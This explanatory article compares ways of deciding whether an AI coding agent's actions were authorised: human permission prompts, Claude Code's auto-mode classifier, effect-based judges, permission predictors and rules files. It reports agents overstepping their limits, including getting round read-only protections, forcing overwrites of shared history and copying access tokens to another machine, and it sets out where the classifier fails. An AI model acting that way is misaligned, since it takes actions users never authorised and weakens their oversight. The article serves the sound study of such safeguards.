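Anthropic tested how well people judge permission prompts in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

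The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. From Anthropic's counts of the cases where the two disagreed, the full comparison works out as follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed a yes from both, the pair would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier did alone.

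The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many similar prompts stop reading them. The decline may also partly reflect who was still answering by then, since people who approve without reading get through more prompts. In the renaming, with one prompt for each of 152 edits, 102 prompts would come after the first 50.

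These figures may not apply directly to file edits, for several reasons. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The testers had no work of their own to lose. They judged commands, whereas a prompt for an edit shows the new text, which may be easier or harder to assess. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Finally, the experiment measured whether people notice an obvious danger. Deciding whether an approval given on Monday covers an edit on Tuesday takes subtler judgment, although users who don't read the prompts will fail at both tasks.

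Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so some of the gap may be because people kept manual approval for riskier work.

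### Why users refuse plans but not prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which earlier put the figure at 93 percent. This high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because someone who judged every prompt correctly would also approve 97 percent if only 3 in 100 deserved a refusal. The experiment is better evidence because the right answer in it was always to refuse.

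Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, 13 times the rate for prompts. The two rates aren't fully comparable, since rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a better draft, whereas refusing a prompt usually stops something the agent needs to do. Still, users apparently do engage when a question comes once and concerns the approach. A plan for the renaming might say that the agent will leave the old folder in place, and a user can object to that without reading any code, but they would find much less to object to in the prompt for the ninety-seventh import correction.

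Fatigue also leads people to turn off permission checks altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses them. Comparing a classifier with a person who reads each request carefully therefore leaves out a large group of users, for whom the realistic alternative to the classifier is no review at all.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in Claude Code, so the classifier usually decides whether an earlier approval applies in those sessions. Scripted runs still started in Manual mode in November 2026, according to the third-party *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

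Anthropic describes three routes that an action can take:

1. Tools that only read or search run at once, as do actions that one of the user's narrow allow rules covers.
2. Edits to files inside the project run without a classifier check, apart from the protected paths that the harness treats separately. Anthropic's reasons are that a check would slow routine coding and that users can review the edits through version control.
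3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to lean towards blocking answers only yes or no. If it flags the action, the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

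The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't get approval by claiming that the user implicitly agreed earlier. It also removes the results of tool calls, so the classifier can't mistake text planted in a file for the user's consent.

Withholding the agent's messages and tool results from the classifier limits what it can check. If the agent corrects all 140 imports with one shell command, the classifier receives the 140 paths but not the search that produced them, so it can't check whether a file on the list really imports the module. In Anthropic's tests, though, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Leaving out the user's messages gave the lowest rate of missed dangers, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked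 for.

In auto mode, a fixed rule based on file location would normally allow all 152 edits in the renaming, and Tuesday's change to the login code, without a check by the user or the classifier. The classifier's accuracy therefore matters less for file edits than one might expect.

Anthropic also commissioned a company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about this kind of attack, wants more independent confirmation. The test also provides little evidence about the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With no permission checks at all, only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against them.

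### Mistaking an earlier yes for consent

To measure what the classifier misses, Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In each, the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised. Either an employee refused the action at the time or somebody flagged it afterwards. The full system let 17 percent of them through, about 9 of the 52. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. The collection also can't include overreach that nobody noticed.

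The first stage alone missed only 6.6 percent, so most of the misses came from the second stage, where the model reasoned about the case and allowed an action that the first stage had correctly blocked.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly accepted something in the conversation as consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes, and the classifier interpreted this as permission to force an overwrite of the shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier took that as standing permission for something with larger consequences. In terms of the carry-forward argument, it treated the new action as similar to the old one in the respects that mattered.

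To prevent this, Anthropic already instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. Anthropic tried rewording these instructions further but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It says that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

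*Ajar* (2026), which measures what various agent defences let through, reports that auto mode allowed every call it was shown when the user's own message contained the instruction. Users would mostly want this, since a direct request is better evidence of consent than a similar approval from an hour ago, but they would want it less if they had pasted in instructions without reading them. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the classifier is supposed to refuse even if the user asks.

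*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guardrail models, which are general-purpose models for screening actions, change their verdicts when the user's authorisation changes. Each scenario places one operation in four contexts that differ in what the user has authorised. The main test has 40 scenarios, or 160 inputs. On one set of 24 linked pairs, the number of pairs with both verdicts right ranged from 4 to 23.

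### A stress test built on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its extent wasn't, such as asking the agent to cancel "my stale job" where several jobs had similar names. The tasks were cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old branches and stored files. For each request, a fixed policy defined which targets the user had authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

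| Actions | Total | Unauthorised | Unauthorised but allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |
| Those the classifier checked | 160 | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits inside the project | 93 | 51 | 51 | 100% |

The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions that reached it (31.9 percent). Overall, auto mode raised the number of tasks the agent completed safely from 38 to 42 out of 128.

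The 81.0 percent miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, as Ji and colleagues stress. Their figure covers the whole system, so it counts every unauthorised edit inside the project as a miss, although the classifier never receives those edits. Their 70.3 percent for actions the classifier did check isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figure either, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases arose by accident in ordinary sessions. Deliberately difficult tests produce more misses, and none of these figures gives the miss rate for agent actions in general.

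Which figure is more useful depends on the request. "Rename `src/auth` to `src/identity`" leaves little doubt about the target, so the stress test probably overstates the risk. "Tidy up the old login files" is close to what Ji and colleagues tested, so the user can't rely on the classifier to work out which files they meant.

The result for edits depends partly on the test's setup. Its project folders contained files that represented the state of live systems, so changing one counted as deleting a stored object or cancelling a job. In an ordinary repository most edits are easier to undo, which is Anthropic's reason for skipping them. That reason is weaker for a project that keeps operational settings next to its source code.

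A model labelled the actions, though a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled. The test dates from April 2026. By August, after a two-week trial with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks had fallen from 12 to 7 percent. Those attacks don't resemble ambiguous requests, so they can't show whether the 70.3 percent would be lower today.

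### Fixed rules, and judging by effects

A fixed rule avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers, and the user can read it in advance. But the effects of an approved command depend on the project's files, as with `npm test`. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for rebuilding a program. In one project it removes only old build output, but in another it also deletes the source code and the Git history.

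They compared several judges on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 ordinary development requests that lead to harm if the agent carries them out naively. The second has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. Each of these has a safe twin, with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin is always a mistake. The figures are percentages:

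| Judge | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden behaviour | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 71.6 | – |
| Rule-based checker | 15.0 | 69.6 | 2.0 |
| Three guardrail models | 16.0–18.8 | 62.7–94.1 | 0–15.7 |
| Auto mode | 14.8 | 62.7 | 3.9 |
| Caper | 6.7 | 7.8 | 1.0 |

The rule-based checker and auto mode did about equally well on SABER, and neither was much better than having no judge. The checker passes unclear cases to a model, so it isn't purely rule-based. Auto mode ran with a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its result reflects the design more than the product Anthropic ships.

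Caper, the researchers' own system, runs each command in an isolated container with no network access, records what changed, and gives a short report of the effects to a model that decides whether they fit the user's request. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state. Observing the effects seems to matter more than being stricter. When the same model only predicted the effects from the command and the files it used, harm was even lower, at 3.9 percent, but the model blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins.

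When the model received only the report of effects and the command, harm occurred in 1.0 percent of the 102 tasks. When it also received the whole conversation, harm rose to 7.8 percent. The user's request to run the tool may have made the tool's side effects look authorised, which would fit Anthropic's account of false consent. But the difference is only seven tasks, and each task ran once.

Caper covers only shell commands and leaves file edits to the harness. It also can't undo anything that leaves the container, so a deployment would have to keep commands from reaching real services until the model has decided. Still, its method suggests a better way to store an approval. A harness could record that `npm test` changed nothing outside a temporary folder when the user approved it, and prompt the user again if the command later changes anything outside that folder.

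### Predicting what the user would say

Another approach is to learn from the user's past answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel service. They could answer always or never, or they could say yes or no for now and have the assistant ask again next time.

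The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's answers from their earlier ones and from those of similar people. The data covered 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, and the model was right 85.1 percent of the time. Always answering yes would have been right 69.3 percent of the time, because people mostly agreed to share. Without any of the user's own earlier decisions, the model was right only 66.9 percent of the time, which is worse than always answering yes. Having one to four earlier answers from the user raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

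When the model is unsure, it can leave the decision to the user. When it answered only if its confidence was at least 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but it answered only 25.9 percent of the requests and left the other 74.1 percent to the user. Without a threshold, it wrongly granted 15.2 percent of the requests that people had refused, or roughly 350 of 2,319.

These figures cover only requests that participants answered with "always" or "never", because the model was trained and tested only on those answers. On average, participants gave one of the two answers to about 45 percent of requests. For the other roughly 55 percent, they wanted the assistant to ask again, and the study doesn't test whether a model could recognise those cases.

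A predictor can also learn people's mistakes. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary and participants believed it, they shared the data about 78 percent of the time. A predictor trained on those answers would expect users to keep sharing such data at a similar rate, although they might have refused had they known the data was unnecessary.

The participants answered questions about hypothetical data sharing, so nobody knows how well the accuracy would carry over to file edits. People's preferences about sharing music or medical data may be fairly stable, but whether someone accepts a change to login code depends heavily on what the change does, and past approvals of import corrections provide little information about that.

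### Leaving the decision to the agent

The agent has read more of the relevant material than anyone or anything else that could decide whether an earlier approval applies. But it would be judging an action it has already proposed, and a hostile file may have influenced it. If the harness leaves the decision to the agent, the user can set limits only through instructions in the conversation or in a rules file loaded at the start.

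Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared such a file with an enforced gate. Three coding agents worked on small projects with their permission prompts switched off. Each project included something that could lead them to cross a boundary, such as a destructive shortcut or an instruction planted in a file. For three of the four kinds of boundary, the gate could sit between the agent and an imitation web service, where it used a fixed list rather than a model to block requests.

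With the gate in place, agents tried to cross these boundaries in only 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. OpenCode running a DeepSeek model made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every one. These numbers are too small to show whether the file helped. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the runs with and without the file were done only with the gate on at these boundaries, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would have got through if the file were the only safeguard. In 45 runs with no gate and a file of neutral text, the forbidden request reached the service 7 times.

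The gate had a perfect record because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance. A user can do the same for a folder or a command, but not for a purpose.

Agents can also apply a written rule too broadly, because the effect of a limit that exists only as text depends on how each agent interprets it. One line in Dhuri's file required certain operations to carry an extra key, so that accidentally repeating a request would do no harm. OpenAI's Codex CLI applied the line to parts of the program that the task hadn't mentioned, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. The other agents' scores barely changed with the same file.

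Lim and Neo (2026) give clearer evidence about explicit bans. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, they took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a model continue it by writing the user's next messages and the results of the agent's tool calls. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. All the models tested sometimes got round the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra most often. When the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 continued.

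In another scenario, the user asked questions, such as why some code was slow, but never requested a change. Kimi K3 treated the questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. Serious overreach was uncommon, with average scores between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. A model had invented the tool results, so no real files were at risk, though the agents seldom seemed to suspect this.

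Developers find the same weakness when they monitor their own models at work. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised to keep a task running. In one example, the user had only asked it to keep a job alive, but when the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart the job.

A harness can still use the agent's judgement about whether an earlier approval applies. If the agent doubts that Monday's approval covers Tuesday's edit, the harness can prompt the user, which interrupts them once. But if the agent is confident that the approval covers the edit, the harness needs an independent check, because an agent that had misread the task or followed a planted instruction would be just as confident.
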